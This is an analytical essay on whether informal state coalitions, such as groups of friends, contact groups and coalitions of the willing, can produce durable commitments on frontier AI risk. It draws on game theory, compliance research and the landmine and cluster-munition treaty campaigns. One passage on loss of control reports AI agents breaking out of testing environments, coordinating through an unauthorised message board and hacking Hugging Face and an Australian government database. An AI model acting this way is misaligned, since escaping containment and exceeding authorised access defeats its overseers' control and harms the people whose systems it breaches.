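# Can informal diplomatic coalitions produce durable commitments on frontier AI risk?

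## What informal coalitions are and what makes a commitment durable

An *informal coalition* is a group of states that acts together by political agreement, with no founding treaty and usually no independent secretariat (a permanent staff that works for the whole group). Its members may publish a statement or simply begin to coordinate, and no parliament ratifies the agreement. Governments have used such coalitions to help end civil wars, intercept shipments of weapons material and restrict missile exports. Since 2023 they have also used them for artificial intelligence.

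By December 2026 governments had signed many statements on *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The three described here are not treaties. In November 2023, all 28 governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, along with the European Union, signed a declaration on the risks of such models, Computer Weekly reported. In September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. In November six governments and ten companies were the first to sign the Paris Call, which the Prime Minister of Canada released as a *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

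Governments are paying attention to AI. It came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, whereas only five delegations mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It is much harder to tell whether governments' promises will still affect what anyone does in five years. A *durable commitment* is a promise that changes its signatories' behaviour in ways that are burdensome to them, and that survives a change of government or a security shock. A *signal* is a statement that shows a position but changes little of what its signatories do. Signals are useful because governments need to know where others stand before they can agree on anything firmer, but relying on a signal as if it were a commitment causes problems.

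### Friends, contact groups and coalitions of the willing

A *group of friends* is a small set of states that supports a UN process, a mediator or a cause. Álvaro de Soto, the UN mediator in El Salvador's civil war, formed the first one in 1990 out of Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela. De Soto ran the talks. Each of the four states had its own relationship with the government or the guerrillas, and he drew on those relationships when he needed help moving the talks forward, as Whitfield (2025) recounts in *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World*.

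A *contact group* is a small group of states that have influence over a conflict or dispute and coordinate their dealings with the parties. Its members usually lead the diplomacy themselves. In the late 1970s Canada, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany formed one to negotiate Namibia's independence from South Africa.

A *coalition of the willing* is a group of states that act or adopt a rule without waiting for universal consent. Many people know the phrase from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it also covers cooperation other than war. In the same year, the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members cooperate to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons material.

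Diplomats do not use these names consistently, and Whitfield warns that the labels are little help in judging a group's function, duration or impact. The Ukraine Defence Contact Group, for example, is effectively a coalition of the willing, because its members coordinate military supplies to one side of a war. According to Biedermann and Stephen's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, it dates from April 2022, after Russia's veto had paralysed the UN Security Council, and has 57 member states plus the European Union. The label "Friends" is used just as loosely, both for four governments pressing the parties to a civil war and for the 27-state Group of Friends of the Protection of Civilians. Article 36's *With Friends Like These* (2023) describes the latter's contributions as largely joint statements to Security Council debates.

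### How they differ from treaty bodies and from the G7

In *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020), the political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal define an informal intergovernmental organisation by three features. It has at least three member states, represented by people senior enough to make political commitments. The states share explicit expectations but have no treaty. They meet repeatedly but have no secretariat or headquarters.

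A treaty body such as NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency differs on the last two points. States join by ratifying a legal text, and a permanent staff runs the organisation between meetings. That staff can come to act independently of member governments. Some governments fear this, while others want it because a neutral party can hold members to their promises. Many bodies fall between the two types, with a secretariat but no treaty, or a treaty but no secretariat.

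The G7 and G20 are informal by this definition. They have no treaty, and in the G20 a rotating chair does the work of a secretariat. They differ from the three kinds of group above mostly in being standing clubs, with fairly fixed membership, annual leaders' meetings and an agenda that covers whatever is pressing. A contact group or a group of friends typically deals with one conflict or cause and may dissolve when that is over. Vabulas and Snidal exclude UN contact groups from their data because they organise bargaining inside a formal organisation. *Organization without delegation* (2013), which first set out the concept, included groups of that sort, but Vabulas and Snidal later corrected this. They also exclude one-off conferences, so a declaration that leaders sign once, with no further meetings, would not count as an informal organisation.

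Jochen Prantl studies the groups that Vabulas and Snidal exclude. In *Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council* (2005), Prantl argues that such groups offer "exit", a way around the Council's structural constraints, and "voice", a say for states with a stake in a conflict in how the Council handles it. A small group works out the solution, and the Council then gives it legitimacy. Prantl's book *The UN Security Council and Informal Groups of States* traces this process in Namibia, El Salvador and Kosovo, and presents the groups as a way for the UN to adapt without amending its constitution. Informal coalitions can therefore work with formal bodies rather than compete with them, and some of the best-known ones worked because a formal body backed them.

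Most of what informal coalitions produce is *soft law*, which consists of written commitments that states mean to follow but that are not legally binding. These range from press releases and communiqués to detailed memoranda of understanding. In *Soft Pooling*, Abbott and Biersteker (2024) point out that states can make decisions jointly without creating legal obligations or authorising any international body to act for them.

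Non-binding commitments can be very exact, though people debating AI often confuse "non-binding" with "vague". The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 states, imposes no legal duties, but its members follow a common export policy for a tightly specified list of missile equipment, software and technology.

### Frontier AI and the risks at issue

The risks that governments keep naming fall under misuse and loss of control. Countries already agreed at Bletchley, according to the UK government's announcement, that substantial risks may come from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems in controlling it.

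Misuse means that a person uses a capable model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a weapon. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that severe risks could arise if a model gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. China is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

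*Loss of control* means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. In 2023 this was largely a forecast. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI described the episode in September. The same month, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

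The Australian case shows why this is an awkward diplomatic problem. The harm occurred in Australia, but the company that could have prevented it is in California. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, nearly all of them in the United States or China, which the Center calls the two "AI superpowers". Most governments that sign statements on frontier AI have no such company at home, so they are largely asking others to change.

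### Four questions to put to a promise

Four questions separate a durable commitment from a signal, and they apply to missiles, carbon emissions and ceasefires as well as to AI:

1. Did members change their behaviour at a cost to themselves?
2. Did the promise survive a change of government or a security shock?
3. Could a breach be seen?
4. Did outsiders come to act on it?

A government gives up little when it promises something it would have done anyway, or something that burdens only others. A country with no missile industry gives up nothing by joining the missile regime, while an exporter that keeps to the regime's list loses sales. It therefore makes sense to look at what the members with something to lose did differently because of the promise. The answer is always partly a guess, because nobody observes what a state would have done without it. For frontier AI, the members with something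 to lose are those that host a developer, buy heavily from one, or could close a large market to one.

Vabulas and Snidal found 149 informal organisations created since 1815, and 130 of them still existed in some form in 2017. Only 13 percent had ended without a replacement, compared with 34 percent of formal organisations. But they caution that the informal ones are younger and have had less time to fail. They also acknowledge that their data may favour established groups that leave records. If so, the true failure rate is probably higher, since researchers could easily miss a group that met twice and then stopped.

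The bigger problem is that these figures measure how long bodies survive, and a body can survive after its members' promises lapse. France, Germany and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991. Relations within it cooled after a national-conservative party won Poland's 2015 election, and by 2018 the German chancellor was trying to revive it, yet it counts as a survivor in the data. Security shocks can end a group more abruptly. The Friends of Georgia, which included Russia, ended when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. An informal promise does not legally bind an incoming government, so something else has to deter that government from abandoning it.

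Informal commitments also don't reliably become firmer with time. Eleven of the 149 groups later acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, and full formalisation took more than 20 years on average. The first countries signed the Bletchley Declaration three years ago.

**Visibility.** Others can see a breach only if the promise is precise enough to break and someone can check. The missile regime's list meets the first condition because an item is either on it or not. The Proliferation Security Initiative mostly does not, because its members decide case by case whether to take part in an exercise, and a state that declines has broken no promise. *Verification*, meaning checking by others that a party does what it promised, is inherently difficult for informal security groups. Vabulas and Snidal found that 32 percent of informal organisations deal mainly with security, against 4 percent of formal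 ones, which they attribute partly to secrecy. States like these groups because they need not record votes or leave a paper trail, but that also makes it hard for outsiders to know who has kept their word. On AI, even the wording is unsettled. Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent tasks, but the same passage in the version Ottawa released that day omits it.

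A *holdout* is a state or company that stays outside the coalition but whose conduct matters to the problem. Some commitments influence holdouts too, and the standard test of how far this influence can extend is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Influence over holdouts is critical for frontier AI, because a coalition without the main developers, or the governments that regulate them, reduces risk only to the extent that outsiders respond to it.

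A group can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Proliferation Security Initiative contains almost no promise that a member could break, yet its membership grew sevenfold between 2003 and 2020 and it organised significant seizures of weapons shipments. A detailed, checkable rule that no important exporter follows would have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Vabulas and Snidal conclude that states use informal bodies mainly for deliberation, consensus-building and coordination, and still need formal ones to strengthen commitments. Their conclusion should lower expectations for informal AI diplomacy somewhat, but it isn't decisive, because the missile regime is also informal and its members have a common rule to keep.

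The number of signatories, which news coverage of AI diplomacy tends to lead with, is a poor measure of whether a commitment will last. The number rises easily. The September call had 20 countries behind it at launch, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 a day later. The total counts a state that hosts a frontier developer the same as one with no AI industry, so it doesn't show how much signatories must give up to comply. Governments also sign at the start, before any election or crisis has tested the promise. Adding signatories does not make a vague text checkable, and may make it vaguer if drafters soften it to attract more states. The count also leaves out non-members, whose conduct may decide the outcome. After OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, the French safety group CeSIA still objected that it lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026)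 reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

In 2009 the writer Moisés Naím, whom Whitfield quotes, proposed a better way of counting, which is to find the "smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". For frontier AI that number is probably very small, and it is hard to see how such a group could leave out the United States and China. Neither government was among the first signatories of the September call or the Paris Call. They did reach a narrow deal with each other on AI incidents that autumn, and these two countries may matter more than the next twenty signatories of either call.

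## How a promise without legal force can hold, and when it fails

A government that breaks an informal promise breaks no law, whereas international custom requires states to carry out in good faith the treaties they have joined. Without that rule, a promise may have very little effect. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that promise to match each other's emission cuts and then decide how much to cut. If both are free to go back on their word, their promises are "cheap talk", and they emit as much as they would have with no agreement.

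That model covers a single encounter, but governments deal with each other for decades. They also answer to voters and need to keep other partners. Each of these pressures can hold a government to a promise that no court will enforce, and theorists can say fairly precisely when some of them will fail.

### Why governments avoid treaties

An informal agreement is quicker to make than a treaty because no legislature has to ratify it. Governments can also keep it private and change or drop it later. In the agreement that ended the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, the Kennedy administration privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, and they were gone by the following April. A treaty would have required a public text and the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, at a time when both sides' forces were on alert.

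This account assumes that governments choose the form that suits the problem. Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that domestic politics matters too. Governments may choose informality because a formal organisation would be rejected at home, or because their negotiators have autonomy and want to keep it. When states disagree about how formal a body should be, the more powerful ones tend to get the form they prefer. If Roger is right, the absence of a treaty is weak evidence about how seriously a group's members take the problem, because the reason may only be that one powerful member could not have got a treaty through its legislature.

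The legal scholar Guzman points out that states already struggle to make their promises believable, yet they often make this harder by using soft law or leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement. One explanation is that sanctions between states leave the parties worse off overall. A trade penalty, for example, hurts the country that imposes it as well as its target. Harder law deters more breaches, but each breach that still happens does more total harm to the parties. States that expect to fall short occasionally may therefore prefer softer agreements.

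An agreement without legal obligation can still have the other features that give law its strength. Scholars who study how law-like an agreement is look at obligation, precision and delegation, which gives a third party authority to interpret the rules and settle disputes. An agreement can be strong on any of these and weak on the rest. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, is precise but non-binding. Many AI declarations are weak on all three, and putting the same words into a treaty would add only the obligation.

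### Repeated dealings and slow detection

Governments that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep their promises, because a state that cheats may lose the others' cooperation later. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two states have promised each other to limit some weapon, and in each round both choose whether to hold back or cheat. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state gets more in any single round by cheating, whatever the other does, so two states that met only once would both cheat and get 1 each.

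Now suppose they meet indefinitely, and each holds back until the other cheats, then cheats for ever. Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to this one, from 0 (only the present matters) to 1 (the next round matters just as much). Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total. Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5.

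This assumes that the other state notices the cheating after one round. If detection takes two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*², so *w* must be at least 0.71. If detection takes four rounds, *w* must be at least 0.84. Slow detection can therefore cause a deal to fail between two states that would have kept it under better monitoring, even though neither has become less trustworthy.

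The weight reflects both patience and the chance that the same people will still be in charge next round. If a leader cares only about their own time in office and has a 30 percent chance of losing it each round, their *w* can be at most 0.7. That is comfortably enough if cheating is detected after one round, but slightly too low if detection takes two. An upcoming election can therefore weaken an informal deal before the vote. Frontier AI may be a hard case on both counts, since a developer can train several models in the time a government needs to discover that one of them broke a limit.

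In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Barrett (1998) treats a flaw in the policy of cheating for ever as central to the subject. Once someone has cheated, both states get 1 per round when they could get 3, so both would gain from forgiving the breach and starting again. Governments can talk to each other, so they probably would, but the threat doesn't deter a state that expects to be forgiven.

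A more believable policy is to make the cheater hold back alone for as many rounds as it cheated, while the victim takes advantage. In the game above, the victim gets 5 in each of those rounds, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. A state thinking of cheating once compares 5 followed by 0 with 3 followed by 3, and holds back if *w* is at least 0.67. Because this punishment is milder than the extreme one, states must be more patient for it to deter them.

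Reputation adds to the punishment, since states outside the deal may also become warier of the cheat. This works only if they learn of the breach and take it as evidence of how the cheat would deal with them. A government that misreports its missile stocks may still find plenty of countries willing to trade with it.

Barrett (2016) describes an experiment, run with the economist Astrid Dannenberg, that imitates climate negotiations and offers some evidence of what scrutiny alone can do. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the players agreed on a common goal for a pot of chips and pledged their own contributions. They got a substantial payout if the pot passed a threshold, but they knew only the range in which the threshold lay. Adding a review of the pledges led players to set higher targets and, indirectly, to pledge more, but not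 to contribute more. The result may understate what review does between governments, because players in a laboratory have no voters and no decades of shared history. It is still a reason not to judge a review process by the ambition of the pledges it produces.

### Voters, and money already spent

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for leaders to make a promise or threat believable. They can *tie hands*, by creating a situation in which people at home will punish them for not following through, or *sink costs*, by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. Fearon was writing about crises and grand strategy. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the distinction to international bodies, which might bind their members or only let them show that they are serious.

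The two methods differ in how long they encourage a government to keep its promise. Building a costly inspection agency shows that a government means what it says at the time. Once the money is spent, the agency encourages compliance only by making it cheaper. Tied hands give a leader a lasting reason to comply, since the penalty comes only with a breach. But voters punish the leader who made the promise, so a successor who campaigned against it can drop it without penalty and may even gain votes. Domestic audiences are therefore fairly good at holding a leader to a promise within one term, but poor at preserving it across a change of government.

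Voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard about, so governments that choose informality to keep a deal quiet give up this source of pressure. The secret US promise to remove its missiles from Turkey could hold without pressure from voters because it called for a single act within a few months, which the Soviet Union could check for itself. A secret promise to refrain from something for ten years is much harder to keep.

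### Norms that spread

A promise can outlast its makers if keeping it becomes a *norm*, a shared standard of proper behaviour for states. Political scientists describe norms as developing in three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt the norm. If enough governments adopt it, it reaches a tipping point and spreads in a *norm cascade*, as others follow for the sake of legitimacy, conformity and self-esteem. Finally, governments take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

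Women's suffrage fits this pattern well. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for 20 countries to give women the vote, and none did so before then without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. About 48 more countries followed in the next 20 years, some with little or no domestic campaign.

Norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them, or about 64 UN members today. Roughly a third of that number backed the September 2026 call on frontier AI. But this threshold is only a rule of thumb, because some states matter more than others.

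Norm theory explains the past better than it predicts the future. It has no firm explanation for why norms reach a tipping point when they do, and many never reach one. Researchers also tend to study norms that succeeded, and even those can spread slowly. Suffrage took 82 years to reach its tipping point, and a norm that slow would help little with risks from the next few generations of AI models. Norms seem most useful for making a promise last once governments already keep it for other reasons.

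### Why coalitions stay small

The repeated game has two players. With more players, a state can do better by never joining, and it breaks no promise by staying out. International custom requires states to keep the agreements they make, but not to make any.

Suppose, following Barrett's model, that 20 identical states face a common danger. A state that holds back gives up 10 but provides a benefit of 3 to every state, itself included. If only one state holds back, it has a net loss of 7. If all 20 do, each receives 60 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 50 per state and 1,000 in total.

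States first decide whether to join a coalition. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. With three members, restraint would bring each member a benefit of 9 and a loss of 10, so they would not restrain themselves. With four, the benefit rises to 12 and the loss stays at 10, so they restrain themselves and each gains 2 overall.

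The coalition also stops at four members. If one left, the other three would give up and the leaver would gain 0 instead of 2, so none leaves. An outsider has no reason to join either, since it would gain 5 as the fifth member but already gains 12 without contributing. Only the four members contribute, and they gain 2 each while the other 16 states gain 12 each. The total is 200, a fifth of what full participation would bring.

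If the cost of restraint rises from 10 to 55, the stable coalition grows to 19 members, because 18 would
get a benefit of only 54 each, less than the cost, and give up. The coalition of 19 achieves a total gain of 95 out of a possible 100, but even 100 is very little. Barrett finds that, in the model generally, self-enforcing agreements can hold nearly every state only when the total gains from cooperation are small, which makes a long list of signatories less impressive.

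The coalition stops at four members even though Barrett assumes at this stage that members always keep their word. When Barrett drops that assumption and lets states punish each other over repeated rounds, four is again the largest number that can sustain full cooperation with these payoffs. The worst thing members can do to a cheat is abandon the deal, and the same threat stops members from leaving, so a group that can prevent departures can also prevent cheating. Informal coalitions lack a legal duty to comply, but in this model that duty would not have made them any larger.

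Something else has to make it costly for countries to stay out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members, and Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free riders. William Nordhaus's proposed climate club would use tariffs on non-members for a similar purpose.

Barrett's model assumes identical states that choose only whether to hold back, so it cannot predict the exact size of a real coalition. Other assumptions give more hopeful results. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022) let members cooperate only partly and find that a coalition can then start small and grow large. But their model has a trade-off between narrow, deep and long-lived agreements and broad, shallow ones.

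Nearly all frontier AI developers are in two countries, so frontier AI is closer to a two-player game, the one case where Barrett's model always allows full cooperation between sufficiently patient states. This is a reason for some optimism about narrow deals between the United States and China, but other governments need another source of influence.

### Do states keep only easy promises?

States mostly comply with the treaties they sign, and seldom because anyone threatens them. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, and others in what critics call the *managerial school*, conclude that punishment is largely irrelevant. They argue that states usually fall short because a text is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to carry it out or because circumstances have changed, and that the remedies are clearer rules, practical help and openness. If they are right, the lack of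 legal force should be only a small handicap for informal coalitions, which can provide all three remedies without it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, object that high compliance may only mean that states choose easy promises. They compare the managerial school to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts few wrong notes at its concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. A treaty's difficulty is its *depth*, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

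In their model, deeper agreements need harsher punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Their example has two countries with tariffs of 100 percent and an interest rate of 5 percent. A deal to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country can retaliate for two periods. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

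The history of arms control gives a good deal of support to the argument that states keep many agreements because those agreements require little change. The SALT interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Trade supports the related claim that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. Either party to a dispute could previously veto a ruling, but under the new World Trade Organization only a unanimous vote could block one.

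The START and INF treaties don't fit this pattern. START cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40 percent and the INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, both without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to know how far these treaties changed anyone's plans. That seems fair for START but less convincing for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it dissolved, although Soviet politics were already changing.

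The managerial school reasonably argues that openness can deter violations even if no sanction follows, because a state expects to gain less from a violation that others will discover. A country that secretly builds extra warships, for example, loses much of the advantage once its rivals know and start building too. But Downs and colleagues point out that this deterrence still depends on other states reacting. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, Japan, Italy and the United States all built ships larger than they had declared or the treaty allowed. The battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced, which is hard to attribute to ambiguous wording. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to some it knew about.

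Norm theory suggests a different reply. The objection measures depth against what states would have done anyway, but norms can change that baseline. A promise that requires little at first could help make a practice normal, and governments might then accept a stricter version. Measuring depth at signing would then miss most of the effect. Suffrage shows that this can happen, but the argument is a bit too convenient, because defenders of weak agreements can use it to excuse almost any of them for decades.

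Whether an informal promise holds depends largely on the kind of problem the states face. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists assume. Many international problems are closer to choosing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by deviating once a rule exists. Frontier AI presents both kinds of problem. A common format for reporting AI incidents is mostly a coordination problem, and an informal group could probably sustain it without any threat. A promise to delay a profitable or militarily useful model is a prisoner's dilemma, so the depth objection applies fully.

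### What the large studies can show

In 2022, a team led by Steven Hoffman published the broadest test of treaties' effects. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders. It then put the outcomes of the 82 better-quality studies on a common statistical scale and combined them.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Within those five fields, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature associated with better results; complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. The team had listed enforcement among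 its planned comparisons in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely to have found this pattern by chance after trying many analyses.

The enforcement result favours Downs and colleagues over the managerial school, but it comes from comparing treaties that governments chose to design differently. The study may overstate the effect of enforcement, because the states that accept penalties may be the ones that already intend to comply. It could also understate the effect if states add penalties mainly to difficult agreements, as they did in trade. Researchers have measured the effects of only a tiny fraction of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, so a treaty with no measured effect may have failed or may not have been studied well enough.

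Two other results are more relevant to informal coalitions. First, treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large negotiations weaken the text, but small groups may also do well because their members already agree. Second, measured effects were larger at signing than at ratification or entry into force. If the effects came mainly from legal force, one would expect the opposite. The authors suspect that negotiating and signing influence governments socially, which an informal group could also do. But governments may equally sign when they were going to change their behaviour anyway.

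These are all treaties, so the evidence on informal promises is indirect. Research on non-binding commitments is thinner and more mixed. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code meant to limit rich countries' recruitment of health workers from poor ones. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* asked informed people in four high-income countries about the code after 11 months and again after four years. Both times, most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code.

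Environmental research is more encouraging. In the 1990s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria ran a project on what happens to environmental agreements after governments sign them. Levy, Young and Zürn (1996) surveyed earlier research for it. The project's main book, edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff (1998), found that governments were often willing to set clearer and more ambitious goals when these were not legally binding, as in the clean-up of the North Sea. They might miss such goals more often but still change their behaviour more than under a modest treaty they fully obeyed. Here the depth objection counts in favour of soft law. The finding rests on case studies, though, and the North Sea states were wealthy neighbours whose ministers met regularly to review progress.

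The G7 has the longest record of scored promises. Researchers at the University of Toronto select commitments from each summit and give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. Converted to a percentage, average compliance in recent decades is roughly 75 percent. George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored the economic pledges of summits from 1975 to 1989 at about 31 percent. The two figures come from different years, topics and scoring methods, so they do not show that the G7 became more reliable. Neither method shows whether a government acted because of its promise, since a leader can score full compliance by announcing a programme that the cabinet has already approved.

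Secrecy hides other informal promises from researchers. Some of these promises hold partly because nobody publicises them, so the missing cases include successes. The US government did not acknowledge its promise to remove missiles from Turkey for years, so a mid-1960s study of informal agreements would have missed one of the most important promises kept until then.

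## Treaties written by the willing without the great powers

Negotiating by consensus gives every participant a veto, so the result can be no stricter than the most reluctant government will accept. States that want stricter terms can leave and write a treaty among themselves. Coalitions of mostly small and middle-sized states have done this three times since 1996, on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Each coalition began informally and produced a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three.

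These treaties come about in much the same way. Talks in a consensus forum stall, and a core group of states announces separate ones. The group works closely with campaigners, sets a deadline, and adopts rules that let a majority approve the text. No single state can then veto the treaty, but the states with the most weapons usually do not join.

### The Ottawa process

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, and it may still work decades after the war ends. In the early 1990s, the main rules on such mines were in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members met between September 1995 and May 1996 to tighten those rules by consensus. They agreed that mines must be detectable and that some types must self-destruct after a set time, but they could not agree on a ban because several military powers wanted to keep their mines and any one of them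 could block it.

By then the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992, was pressing governments for a total ban. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Convention and the Nobel Prize* (1998) credits organisations working in heavily mined countries with drawing the world's attention to the problem. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, describes how campaigners changed the argument by publicising the injuries and tying their cause to principles that governments already accepted, above all the rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also shifted the burden of proof to governments, which had rarely had to explain in public why they needed mines. Many could not explain this very well.

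Canada invited sympathetic governments to a conference in Ottawa on 3–5 October 1996, and 50 took part. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to sign a treaty by December 1997, although nobody had yet negotiated one. He had warned very few governments, and some allies were annoyed. In a consensus forum, reluctant governments could delay a treaty by delaying the talks, but with a fixed signing date they could only choose not to take part.

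A core group that included Austria, Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa divided up the work. Austria wrote the draft treaty, and governments met to discuss it in Vienna in February 1997 and to consider verification in Bonn in April. In Brussels in June, 97 states signed a declaration that supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines and set the final negotiation for Oslo in September. Only states that endorsed the declaration could take full part in Oslo, so everyone with a vote had already accepted the aim.

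The Clinton administration had preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, another consensus body, and joined the Ottawa process only in August. At Oslo it asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, a delay of several years, a definition that excluded mines packaged with anti-tank weapons, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The rules let two-thirds of the participants adopt the text, so the United States could not win these changes by withholding consent. On 17 September it gave up, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

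Price counts 122 states that signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3–4 December. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, gives 121 in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, and adds that three states ratified on the spot. About two-thirds of the world's states signed, well above the third at which norms usually start to cascade. *The Landmine Ban and NGOs* describes the change in how states saw mines as profound and rapid, taking less than fifteen months. Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify in September 1998, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

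The treaty prohibits parties from using, developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations.

The coalition refused the American exceptions to keep the rule simple, and so gave up a member that had one of the largest arsenals and would have pressed others to join. But an exception for Korea would have given other countries a model to copy, since every army can find a border where it would like to keep mines. A total ban is also easier to police, because nobody has to argue about whether a particular mine is permitted. The American record after 1997 suggests that the coalition lost less than one might expect.

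### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives. Many of these fail to explode on landing and then act much like mines. In November 2006 the members of the 1980 convention again failed to agree on serious negotiations, and Norway announced it would hold its own. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. They worked with a coalition of campaigners modelled on the landmine coalition, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. The Dublin rules allowed a two-thirds vote, but the chair never needed one.

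The Oslo process made two compromises that the landmine campaign had avoided. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each can find a single target and can disable itself, which let several European armies keep newer weapons. The treaty also allows parties to fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions. Without this clause, NATO members would have feared for their joint operations with the United States. In return, the treaty requires parties to discourage others from using cluster munitions.

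In 2011 the United States, supported by other large producers outside the new treaty, proposed a weaker agreement under the 1980 convention that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, most of them parties to the new treaty, refused to accept it. Their refusal blocked the proposal because the 1980 convention required consensus, the same rule that had earlier blocked a ban.

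The states seeking a nuclear ban copied the landmine campaign's humanitarian argument more than its procedure. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and the climate. At the last conference, Austria pledged to work for a prohibition, and 127 states eventually endorsed the pledge. The International Campaign to Ban Nuclear Weapons took the role the landmine campaigners had played. The states then worked through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, instead of holding their own talks.

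| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conference | October 1996 | February 2007 | March 2013 |
| Text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 | July 2017 |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 | January 2021 |

On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part. Canada and Norway, which had led the earlier campaigns, stayed away because they rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence. The coalition had therefore lost most of its members with any influence in Washington.

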